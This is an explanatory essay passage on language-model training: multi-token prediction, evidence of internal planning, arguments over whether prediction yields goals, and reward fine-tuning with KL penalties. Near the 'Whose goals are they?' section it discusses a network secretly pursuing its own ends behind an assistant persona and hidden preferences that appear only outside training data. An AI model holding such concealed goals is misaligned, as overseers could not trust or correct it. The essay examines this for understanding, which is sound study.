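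In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues report that a 13-billion-parameter model trained to predict several tokens at once solved more programming problems than a comparable next-token model, with gains of 12 percent on the HumanEval benchmark and 17 percent on MBPP. The method helped larger models more. Models trained to predict four tokens also generated text up to three times faster. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, uses a version that makes the extra predictions in sequence instead of in parallel.

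In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the path-finding experiment with two paths of five nodes. Models trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50 percent accuracy however much data they used. Training the model to predict one additional token raised accuracy to 100 percent with half a million examples.

Huang and colleagues explain the difference using a tiny two-layer network and paths with only a start, a middle and an end node. The second output has to predict the end node, which it can simply copy from the prompt. Learning this trains the first layer to pick out the end node. The second layer can then find the middle node by looking for the connection that leads to the end node. Under next-token training, neither layer helps predict the middle node until the other has learned its part, so the network gets no clear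 signal about what either should do. They found similar attention patterns in a larger Transformer with eight layers.

Multi-token prediction also helps when there is no shortcut to remove. Huang and colleagues used graphs that branch at every node, so the earlier part of the path never determines the next step. Next-token models learned this task and improved with more data and parameters, but multi-token models did better in most settings. The gains on two puzzles were uneven. In Countdown, which asks for a way to combine given numbers to reach a target, predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 60.3 to 64.9 percent. In the other puzzle, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, it raised accuracy from 10.4 to 87.5 percent.

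Multi-token prediction also has drawbacks. Nagarajan and colleagues note that it can harm models with around 300 million parameters, and small models often couldn't fit even their training data under the stricter teacherless objective. Predicting a few extra tokens may also not be enough to teach a model to plan a plot twist a hundred pages ahead.

### Training data with lookahead

Developers can also keep next-token prediction and change the text, as they do to teach models to fill gaps. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, instead copied a piece of the future into an earlier position, between two special markers. In the path-finding example, the answer could become

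7, [later: 1], 5, 1, 8

The model now has to predict the 1 before the 5. This is easier than starting with the 5, because the 1 is one lookup from the goal and the 5 is then one lookup from the 1. The training data mixed these altered examples with ordinary ones so that the model would still learn to write normally. During generation, a user can insert the opening marker and then either supply a subgoal or let the model write its own.

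On graphs with 2, 5 or 20 paths of five nodes each, accuracy rose from chance to 100 percent, even when the model generated the path in the ordinary way, without writing a subgoal first. It had apparently learned to do the lookup internally. With two paths of ten nodes, ordinary generation stayed at about 50 percent, but a model that wrote its own subgoal reached 91 percent after training on subgoals of varying length and position. With a fixed position, it reached only 57 percent.

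Thankaraj and colleagues also tested models on the written-out steps of an algorithm that finds groups of mutually connected nodes. On the hardest version they reported, randomly chosen lookahead raised accuracy from 27 to 48 percent. Choosing useful lookahead for general text is harder because nobody marks the decision points in a novel or an essay. For such text, the researchers suggest placing lookahead at random, which is simple but will often insert a passage that reveals little about the writer's plan.

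### Evidence of planning inside models

These failures might suggest that next-token training considers only the next token. It does score one token at each position, but a Transformer's internal values at that position also feed into later predictions through attention. If a value computed at position 10 would help predict token 50, the loss on token 50 changes the weights to make the network compute it. The full training signal for the computation at position i is

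sum over all positions j ≥ i of ∂(loss at position j) / ∂(weights used at position i)

Only the term with j = i concerns the immediate prediction. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, removed the other terms and compared the resulting "myopic" models with normally trained ones. The myopic models should do worse if normal training makes a model prepare information specifically for later use, which they call pre-caching. Removing the terms should do little harm if the information that helps now also happens to help later, a possibility they call breadcrumbs.

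They first designed a task that requires pre-caching. Each position contains a random number x. With a small probability p, the network has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. Otherwise, it has to repeat the current number. A small two-layer network cannot easily compute ten sines at once, so it needs to compute each one at an earlier position, where the result is not yet useful.

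With p = 0.3, normal training reached a loss of 0.003, and myopic training reached 1.03. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26. With p = 0.01, there is a 90 percent chance that no later position will need a given sine, but normal training still reached 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic training. Next-token models can therefore learn to compute values for later positions even when those values usually go unused.

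The evidence for pre-caching was weaker on ordinary language. Small models, about the size of GPT-2, lost little performance from myopic training, which suggests the breadcrumbs explanation. The drop in performance grew with model size and was no longer negligible for Pythia 2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that the amount of lookahead depends on the task. The internal values of models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar contained information mainly about the next few tokens, while those of models trained on a path-finding task contained a good deal about more distant ones. This was true for both next-token and multi-token training.

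The clearest example in a commercial model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the model represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit", at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. According to Anthropic's summary, the researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

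The model could have represented "rabbit" without that affecting the line, so the researchers changed the representation. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. The planned word therefore influenced the words leading up to it. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* presents the finding as evidence against the view that language models are just sophisticated autocomplete. The finding refutes the idea that they never plan beyond the next word, but this plan covered only one line. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also gone through post-training, so the experiment can't show how much of the ability came from next-token prediction.

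An even smaller example shows why next-token prediction would reward some planning. In a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, one of the researchers describes asking Claude what to call someone who studies the stars. The model has to anticipate "astronomer" to begin its answer with "An" rather than "A", so the loss on the current token directly rewards anticipating the next one.

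### Which plans a model can learn

Both the rhyme and the path require the model to settle a later token first, but a model trained on next-token prediction does no better than chance on the path. This is probably because an incomplete plan helps with the rhyme but not with the path. In the couplet, expecting "rabbit" makes words such as "hunger" more likely, and even a vague expectation of some word that rhymes with "grab it" helps a little. A model can therefore improve its planning gradually, and each improvement lowers the loss. On the path, an incomplete chain of lookups does not lower the loss at all.

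The graphs that branch at every node support this explanation. In those graphs, choices near the goal need few or no lookups and choices further away need more, so a network can learn the short chains first and extend them. That may be why next-token training made progress on them, even though they contain more decisions than the original graphs.

Next-token training thus seems able to teach a model plans that are short, common in the data, or useful before they are complete. It tends to fail on plans that require many hidden steps to be right before the first word. A model can still learn such a plan when the text gives the steps in a helpful order, as the reversed paths did. Published text often omits these steps or changes their order. For example, a proof usually begins with the lemma that the author discovered last, and a detective novel doesn't include the notes in which the author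 chose the murderer.

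## Why does good prediction not by itself give a model goals?

A goal is a preference over outcomes in the world that guides a system's actions. A language model that picks a rhyme before it writes the line is planning, but its plan concerns only the text. A weather model can forecast floods accurately without having any preference about whether they happen, and log-loss doesn't give a language model that kind of preference either. There are four separate arguments from this point to the conclusion that prediction alone does not make an agent, and all four are disputed.

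### The predictor inside the ideal agent

Even a perfect compressor, free of the limits that Rae himself mentioned, would be only half of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent. AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which is a number. In chess, for example, the reward could be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the agent's rule for choosing actions into one line, which is easier to read as two:

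aₖ = arg max over aₖ, sum over oₖrₖ, …, max over aₘ, sum over oₘrₘ, of (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ

ξ = sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q that output o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ when given the actions a₁ … aₘ

Here m is the last cycle of the agent's life and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over every program that could be its environment, giving shorter programs more weight.

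The second line is the compression part of the formula. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes it as Solomonoff's predictor, extended to include actions. The first line adds a goal, which the predictor lacks, by ranking futures by the total reward in the bracket. Each sum averages over what the environment might do next, and each max picks the best action. The sums and maxes alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before choosing the next.

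Suppose two programs fit everything AIXI has seen so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the predictor gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. Under the shorter program, a left button earns 1 and a right button earns nothing. Under the longer one, the left button earns nothing and the right button earns 10. AIXI expects 0.8 from the left button and 2 from the right, so it presses the right. Replacing every max in the formula with a min leaves the forecasts unchanged but makes the agent press the left button. Without the part of the formula that chooses actions, there would be forecasts of what each button does but no reason to press either.

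The value of m determines how far ahead the agent looks. For example, fetching a key might lose one point now but let the agent open a door worth ten points in the next cycle. AIXI fetches the key if m is the next cycle, but leaves it if m is the current one.

Acting is also harder than predicting, even for an ideal system. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) gives an example in which an agent's first action leads it permanently to either heaven, where every reward is 1, or hell, where every reward is 0. The agent can't know in advance which action leads to heaven, and if it chooses wrong, it can never earn a reward. A predictor that gets the first symbol of a sequence wrong can still predict the rest correctly.

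In another of his examples, one action out of N is right, and the agent learns only whether its latest choice was right. With a million actions, specifying the right one takes about 20 bits, and a predictor that had seen it once could repeat it from then on. But the agent may have to fail 999,999 times before finding it. Solomonoff's predictor has tight general limits on its losses, and examples like these rule out equally general limits for agents.

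No computer can run AIXI, but researchers have built rough approximations. The most capable one that Hutter described in 2012 combined a data-compression method with a search technique from computer Go. It learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. The compression method made the predictions, and the search and the rewards determined the moves.

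Hutter later co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that qualifies his division of labor between prediction and planning. It cites results showing that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. It treats pretraining as a limited approximation of universal compression that improves with scale and could take AI a long way. AIXI's example would suggest adding explicit planning and decision-making, but the report leaves open how much of this today's models already get from the software around them or from fine-tuning with rewards. On this account, developers have less to add, but something still has to specify which outcomes are better, and a more powerful predictor does not do that.

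### Whether prediction is itself a goal

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Sutton rejected the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. "That's not a goal," he said. "It doesn't change the world." Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who had recently won the Turing Award, sees intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In his view, a system without a goal has no standard by which anything it says could be right or wrong.

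Pretraining does not reward a language model for influencing the text it predicts. Developers fix the text before training starts, so the network can lower its loss only by changing its probabilities. With teacher forcing, the next input is the true token whatever the model would have written, so its output cannot affect what comes next. Someone who bets on a football match, by contrast, can influence the result by bribing the goalkeeper. If training rewarded a language model for that kind of influence, its best policy would be to fill the world with strings that are trivial to predict, such as "aaaa". An AIXI agent rewarded for correct predictions might well do something similar.

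During generation, however, the model's tokens affect the world, since people read them and programs carry them out. Sutton objected that even at this stage a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen as a result. Patel replied that anyone can ask a model how a user is likely to respond. Sutton did not count the model's answer as a real prediction, because the model does not change when the user responds differently than it predicted.

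He is right about the weights, which normally stay fixed after training. But a surprising reply also becomes part of the context and changes every later probability, and Patel pointed out that models can correct their own reasoning this way. Conversations in the training data also include both sides, so pretraining does teach a model something about how people respond. But the model has no way to keep what it learns from a reply after the conversation ends.

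Sutton made a partial exception for mathematics, where he accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof because it is "in some way given that goal". Patel had asked about models trained further with reinforcement learning, so the exception fits Sutton's view that the goal must come from something other than text prediction. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he was less dismissive of language models and put them at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

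Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) answers a similar claim, although it responds to commenters on another article and never mentions Sutton. Alexander relies on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensations and adjusts its connections when the predictions are wrong. If the theory is right, people are predictors in much the same sense as language models, and the two have to be compared at one level at a time.

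| Level | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped the learner | Evolution, which selects for survival and reproduction | Companies, which seek profit |
| How it learns | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| What it has learned | Doing sums, keeping away from tigers | Doing sums, tracking the length of a line |

If a system has any goals, they belong in the last row, and the rows above do not determine what goes there. Sutton's argument therefore shows that next-token prediction is not a goal, but a network trained on it might still have goals.

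But the comparison with people leaves out hunger and pain, which evolution supplied and which do not obviously come from predicting sensations. A brain that only predicted would have no reason to prefer eating to starving if it could predict both equally well. Alexander's reply removes a reason for denying that language models have goals, but it doesn't give a reason to expect prediction alone to produce them.

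### Copying the players

A model could perhaps pick up goals from the people who wrote its training text, but it would then pick up their level of skill too. Log-loss rewards matching the frequencies in the data. If amateur chess players blunder in a certain position 30 percent of the time, a model trained on their games learns to give the blunder a probability of 30 percent. A program that draws its moves from those probabilities blunders as often as the amateurs.

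The best-known demonstration comes from the game of Go. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero only on games against itself, with the result of each game as its reward (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). For comparison, they trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted human moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's did, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. The human-trained network's extra accuracy presumably came partly from predicting human mistakes.

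AlphaGo Zero also shows how much search improves play. Its strongest version had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it looked ahead, and 3,055 when the network played the move it rated highest without looking ahead. At those ratings, the weaker player would win a few games in a million.

Sutskever thinks prediction can surpass the people in the data. In an interview with Patel, he suggested asking a good enough model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, he argued, a model that has learned how people's thoughts and characteristics lead to their behavior should be able to extrapolate, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

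A model might be able to predict what someone wiser than every past author would write, but log-loss never tests this, because the training data contain nothing by such a person. The data do contain many speeches that ordinary authors wrote for sages, geniuses and gods. A very accurate predictor might therefore continue a prompt attributed to such a person with an ordinary author's idea of wisdom.

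Chess offers better evidence for a more limited version of Sutskever's claim. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when a model can outplay everyone whose games it has learned from. They first proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, plain sampling is not enough. Suppose k players contribute equally to the data and R(f) is the average quality of player f's moves. A perfect predictor's probabilities are the average of the players' probabilities, so its quality is

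R(model) = (R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)) / k

An average cannot be higher than its highest term. This limit does not apply if the program always picks the most probable move, which is called sampling at a very low temperature. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of position, each with ten legal moves, of which one is good. Each of three players always finds the good move in a different kind of position and picks at random in the other two, so every player finds the good move 40 percent of the time. In the combined data, the good move has a probability of (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or 40 percent, and each bad move has a probability of about 7 percent. A program that samples from these probabilities finds the good move 40 percent of the time, but one that always picks the most probable move finds it every time. The players' random errors are spread over many moves, so the program in effect takes a majority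 vote.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained Transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess between players below a certain rating. The models were given the moves and results as text, without the rules or an image of the board. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent would normally score about 95 percent, so the model trained on players rated up to 1000 clearly surpassed the players in its training data. Most of the improvement came from much better moves in a small share of positions, as one would expect if weaker players lose games through occasional blunders.

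The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues connect this to the diversity of the data, since a vote among players cancels only errors that differ from player to player. If everyone misunderstands a position in the same way, the most probable move is wrong too. AlphaGo Zero could learn to avoid errors that all human players share because it lost games when it made them, but a model trained only to predict human moves is not corrected for repeating those errors.

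Predicting text well can require more than human ability, however. When a text gives a product before its prime factors, for example, a good predictor has to factor the product, while the author only had to multiply the factors. Log-loss still trains the model to use such abilities to continue the text as the author would have, including any mistakes.

Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how much people learn by imitation. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, find the right bait and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals. On either view, copying can preserve a skill that no single person could have invented, but people had to develop that skill by trying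 things out.

### Treating its own guesses as evidence

Copying an expert can fail even when the model predicts the expert perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who is told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model watches many rounds and learns to predict both the expert's choice and the contents of the box, but nobody tells it where the prize is.

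The model predicts as well as possible. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 until the expert acts. If the expert opens box 1, the model predicts with certainty that the prize is there, and it is always right, because the expert would otherwise have opened box 2.

Now the model takes the expert's place. It samples a choice from its own prediction, which amounts to a coin flip, and opens box 1. That choice enters its input in the same form as an expert's choice, so the model again predicts with certainty that the prize is in box 1.

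| Who opened box 1 | Model's probability of a prize | Actual frequency of a prize |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | 1 | 1 |
| The model, at random | 1 | 1/2 |

Half the time there is a frog in the box, an outcome to which the model gave a probability of zero, so its log-loss is infinite. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. If θ is the box that holds the prize and a is the box that someone opens, the two cases need different calculations:

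after watching the expert: P(θ | a) is proportional to P(θ) × P(a | θ)

after acting itself: P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The term P(a | θ) is the probability of choice a if the prize is at location θ. The choice is evidence about the location only if whoever made it knew where the prize was. The notation do(a), from the mathematics of causation, means that an outside decision set the action, so the action gives no information about its usual causes. With the second formula, the model's probability of finding a prize in box 1 stays at 1/2 until it sees the contents, because an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from having chosen them.

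Feedback may not correct the delusion. In another example from the paper, a gambling machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 percent of the time and each other arm 10 percent. Suppose a model imitating this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. This loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best to a third of what they were. But the model also counts its own pull as if the expert had made it, which multiplies the odds by six because an expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best. The odds therefore double, and the model's probability that arm 3 is the best rises from 20 to 33 percent, when it should fall to 8 percent.

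Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, written do(a), it tried more arms early on and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of every run.

A similar problem can arise in text. Suppose someone asks a base model when a little-known bridge opened, and the model samples 1893 from a wide spread of guesses. In its training data, writers who gave an exact year had usually looked it up. The model therefore predicts the rest of the answer as if 1893 were an established fact, and may add an opening ceremony in that year. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected it twice.

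Exposure bias should shrink as a model gets better at predicting the expert, but Ortega and colleagues point out that self-delusion remains however large the model is and however much data it has. In their remedy, the model makes its own choice and sees the result, then an expert who knows the hidden facts reveals what the right choice would have been, and the loss is applied to that answer. Recorded text cannot provide this training, because it does not show what the expert would have done after a choice the expert never made. Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

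This matters less when the model has more of the expert's information. If one of the boxes were labeled "prize", the model would have the same information as the expert, and both formulas would give the same result. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible wherever the observations reveal enough about the expert's situation. Pasting the menu into the prompt removes most of the fast-food assistant's problem. Chat formats also mark which tokens came from the model, so later training can teach it to treat those tokens differently, although pretraining on ordinary text does little to teach this.

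Giving a predictor the desired outcome and letting it fill in the actions involves the same mistake. Ortega and colleagues warn that choosing a goal is an action and does not provide evidence about the world. Suppose a prompt begins "How I became a millionaire at 25". Many people who could truthfully write that may have won a lottery, so a good predictor may well continue with the purchase of a ticket. Buying a ticket is bad advice for someone who wants to become a millionaire, even though the prediction is sound for someone who did.

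### Portraying characters that have goals

Base models can still write convincingly as people who want things. To continue a story about a burglar, a model has to predict what someone who wants to open the safe would do next. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can infer properties of whoever probably wrote a text, including their beliefs and goals, and represent them internally. These representations then shape what the model writes, much as a person's intentions shape what they say.

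Log-loss rewards this because authors' goals affect their words. If g stands for what the author wants, the model's best prediction is a weighted average:

P(next token | text) = sum over g of P(g | text) × P(next token | g, text)

Suppose 90 percent of a site's product descriptions come from sellers and 10 percent from dissatisfied buyers, and buyers are 50 times as likely to write "it broke within a day". That sentence shifts the odds from 9 to 1 in favor of a seller to 50 to 9 in favor of a buyer, a probability of 85 percent, so the model continues mostly with complaints and demands for a refund. The sentiment neuron, which tracked whether a review was favorable, is a real example of a model representing this kind of information about a text.

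In the 2022 post *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus uses this ability to explain why models like GPT can seem to be agents when given the right prompt, even though they do not pursue one purpose across all their outputs. Janus distinguishes the simulator, the trained network, from the simulacra, the characters and things it portrays. The laws of physics govern both people and rocks, but nobody attributes a person's ambitions to those laws. Similarly, the same network can portray the burglar in one text and a guard trying to catch him in another.

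Portraying a goal-directed character still does not guarantee good decisions. A model portraying a burglar has him do what burglars in its training text tend to do, whether or not it would work. If the story has him guess a combination, the model may continue as if he had known it, which is the same error as in the two-box example. The simulated burglar also gets past the lock if burglars in such stories usually do, even if his method would not open a real lock.

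### Whose goals are they?

People disagree about whether a character's goals also belong to the model, especially now that chat models nearly always portray the same character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) describes assistants such as Claude as characters of this kind. On this view, pretraining teaches the network to portray many personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. That could explain some odd behavior, such as when Claude told Anthropic employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A human character might plausibly say this.

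Anthropic describes two opposite views of whether the network behind the Assistant has goals of its own. In the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the network has its own agency and plays the Assistant only as a means to its own ends. In the other view, the network is like an operating system running a simulation with the Assistant as a person inside it. The network predicts what the Assistant would probably do and has no further purpose. Anthropic's researchers say they are unsure how completely the persona account explains an assistant's behavior.

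For a base model, the training objective favors the operating-system view. Suppose a network had its own preference for stories in which machines defeat people, and gave that ending a probability of 0.6 where the training text has it half the time. The average extra loss would be

½ × log₂(0.5/0.6) + ½ × log₂(0.5/0.4) = 0.029 bits

each time the question came up. Training pushes against any such bias. The pressure is weak if the question seldom comes up, however, and a preference that showed only in situations absent from the training text would cost nothing at all. Janus allows for this by calling GPT a simulator only insofar as it is "inner-aligned", meaning that the network really does what its training objective rewards. Low loss is evidence of that only for the kinds of text on which somebody has measured it.

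Within a single session, it may make little practical difference whether a goal belongs to the network or to the character it is portraying. If a prompt leads a model to portray an embezzler, and a program carries out the bank transfers the model writes, the money is stolen in either case. The difference would appear when the prompt changes. A character's goal should disappear along with the text that evoked it, while a goal of the network's own should reappear under other characters. Researchers can look for this in a base model by prompting it to portray many different characters. This is harder in a chat model, because post-training leads the network to portray the Assistant in almost every conversation, so a goal that is always present could belong to either the Assistant or the network.

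## What has to be added to turn a predictor into an agent?

A base model can write a convincing story about a travel agent booking a flight, but writing the story does not book a flight. To turn the model into an agent, developers train it on examples of good behavior, reward it for successful attempts, and connect it to a program that carries out its commands and reports what happened.

### Imitation, reward and a loop

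Imitation is the supervised fine-tuning described earlier, but for an agent the examples include commands to tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter chat model on 200 records of an expert answering questions with a search tool. They left the search results out of the loss, so the model learned to write queries but not the search engine's replies.

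Copying an expert causes problems when the expert knows more than the model, as in the example with the prize and the frog. Zhai and colleagues built their records from annotations that show which paragraphs contain the answer, so their expert never made a useless search. A model trained on these records sees no examples of what to do after a search fails to help.

With rewards, the model learns from its own attempts. If quality is a matter of opinion, developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. The usual formula is

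P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the score that the reward model gives an answer. An answer that scores one point higher should win 73 percent of the time. People disagree a good deal, however. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two studies in which annotators agreed with one another 68 and 72 percent of the time.

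For mathematics and programming, a program can often provide the reward, typically 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The model makes several attempts at each problem. GRPO, a common training method, subtracts the average reward for the problem from each attempt's reward and uses the difference to raise or lower the probability of that attempt's tokens. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

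The loop of tools and observations lets the model's output affect its later input. In each round, the model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then writes either a command or a final answer. An outer program carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. Zhai and colleagues give the example "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" The first search finds the director's name, and the second uses that name to find the nationality, so repeating the first search can't answer the question.

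This loop resembles AIXI's cycle of actions and observations, except that the reward usually arrives only during training. Afterward, the weights stay fixed, and the agent keeps acting in the ways that earned reward during training.

### The objective and its optimum

Reward alone would ruin a language model as a source of varied text. Korbak and colleagues point out that the best policy is then to put all the probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures perfectly what people want. A model trained this way to write poems about ferrets would write the same poem every time. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

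J(π) = average reward under π − β × D(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before reward training, π is the model in training, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the size of the penalty. To find the best π, write out both averages as one sum:

J(π) = sum over x of π(x) × [r(x) − β × ln(π(x)/π₀(x))]

Now define a new distribution

π\*(x) = π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(x) and substituting it into the sum gives

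J(π) = β × ln Z − β × D(π‖π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. It multiplies each answer's original probability by the exponential of the answer's reward divided by β, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the original model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1, the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for any other, and β is 0.5. The correct answer's weight rises by a factor of e², or about 7.39, to 0.739, while the wrong answers keep a total weight of 0.9. The correct answer's new probability is 0.739/1.639, or about 0.45. It would be about 0.15 if β were 2, and above 0.999 if β were 0.1.

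The optimum stops at 0.45 because certainty would incur too large a penalty. A model that always gave the correct answer would receive a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15, for a total of −0.15, compared with 0.25 at the optimum.

### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues noticed that this formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. The original model's probabilities are the prior, the factor e^(r/β) is the strength of the evidence, and π\* is the posterior. In the example, the odds of the correct answer start at 1 to 9, and evidence of 7.39 to 1 in its favor raises them to 7.39 to 9. The "evidence" here is the assumption that the answer is good by the standard of the reward, not an observation about the world.

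This reading is clearest when the requirement is strict, such as never using a curse word. The posterior is then the original model's distribution with every text that contains a curse removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. A program can sample from it by generating texts with the original model until one contains no curses. Developers can also build this kind of filtering into training. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes STaR, a method in which a model attempts problems, a program discards the failures, and the model trains on the successes by next-token prediction.

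The compression view still applies to the penalty. D(π‖π₀) is the average number of extra nats needed to encode the new model's answers with a code designed for the old one. In the example this is 0.41 nats, or 0.59 bits, per answer. One point of reward offsets 1/β nats, here 2 nats or 2.9 bits, so training favors a change that lengthens the code if it raises the reward enough. What people tend to write therefore still affects the tuned model's answers, but it does not determine the reward.

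Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that the method works because of the penalty rather than the maximization of reward. They point out that maximizing reward without the penalty ruins a model, while other methods of approaching a target distribution work without reinforcement learning. But those methods also need somebody to specify which texts the target should favor. The penalty explains why the model stays fluent, but the preference for certain texts still has to come from the reward or an equivalent.

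In practice, training may not get close to the posterior. The network may be unable to represent it, and developers often stop early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. With checkable rewards, many developers leave the penalty out. The formula then no longer describes where training ends, although the original model still determines which answers appear often enough to be rewarded.

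### Feedback per attempt

A pass-or-fail reward provides far less information than text does. If a model succeeds with probability p, the result of an attempt carries on average

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is at most one bit, when p is one half. Dwarkesh Patel compares this with prediction in his blog post *bits per sample*. Suppose the answer is a single token and the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand. Training on the true answer provides −log₂ p, or about 10 bits. Learning only whether a guess was right provides 0.011 bits, because the model nearly always already knows that it will be wrong.

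Real attempts are also long, so they provide little information per token. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits per token for most of its course. An attempt at a hard reasoning problem takes more than 10,000 tokens, and an agent's attempt at a long task may take a million, but either provides at most one bit. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* puts the number of attempts used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 5.3 million. At one bit each, its reward training provided less than 0.7 megabytes of information in total.

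If rewards provide so little information, a small set of added weights should have room for all of it. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by freezing a model's weights and training only a small added set, called a LoRA adapter. Even the smallest adapters learned as well from rewards as the full network. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) used secret two-digit numbers to measure how much information adapters store under supervised training and under GRPO, which learns from rewards. Supervised training stored 92 percent of the secrets' bits, while GRPO stored none. A model that has to find a secret by guessing is rarely right, so it gets few rewards to learn from.

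Counting raw bits still overstates the advantage of text. Many of the bits in text are useless for the task, such as, in Ord's example, the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, also argues that a reward's single bit is about success at the task, which is what developers want. This could explain why reward training sometimes brings large gains in as few as ten steps. According to the post, repeatedly training a model on its own successes by next-token prediction works less well, even though it provides a signal at every token.

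Many of the bits also come from noise, such as passwords and serial numbers. By the earlier estimate, learning added only about 16 gigabytes to Chinchilla's code for its training text, or about 0.09 bits for each of the 1.4 trillion tokens. The gap is therefore much smaller than Ord's 3 bits per token implies, but 0.09 bits per token is still about 900 times more than one bit per 10,000 tokens.

The limit of one bit applies only to rewards that arrive at the end of an attempt and have two possible values. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post about the debate, quotes the researcher Susan Zhang as saying that intermediate rewards could provide more. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever favors value functions, which estimate during an attempt how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong without having to finish the game. Sutskever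 added that a value function would make training faster, but that anything learned with one could also be learned without it.

Few published data show how much a model can improve with more reward training. Ord has argued that developers need about 10,000 times as much computation in reward training to match the gain from letting a model write 100 times as much when it is used. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind such estimates are limited.

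### Added or selected abilities

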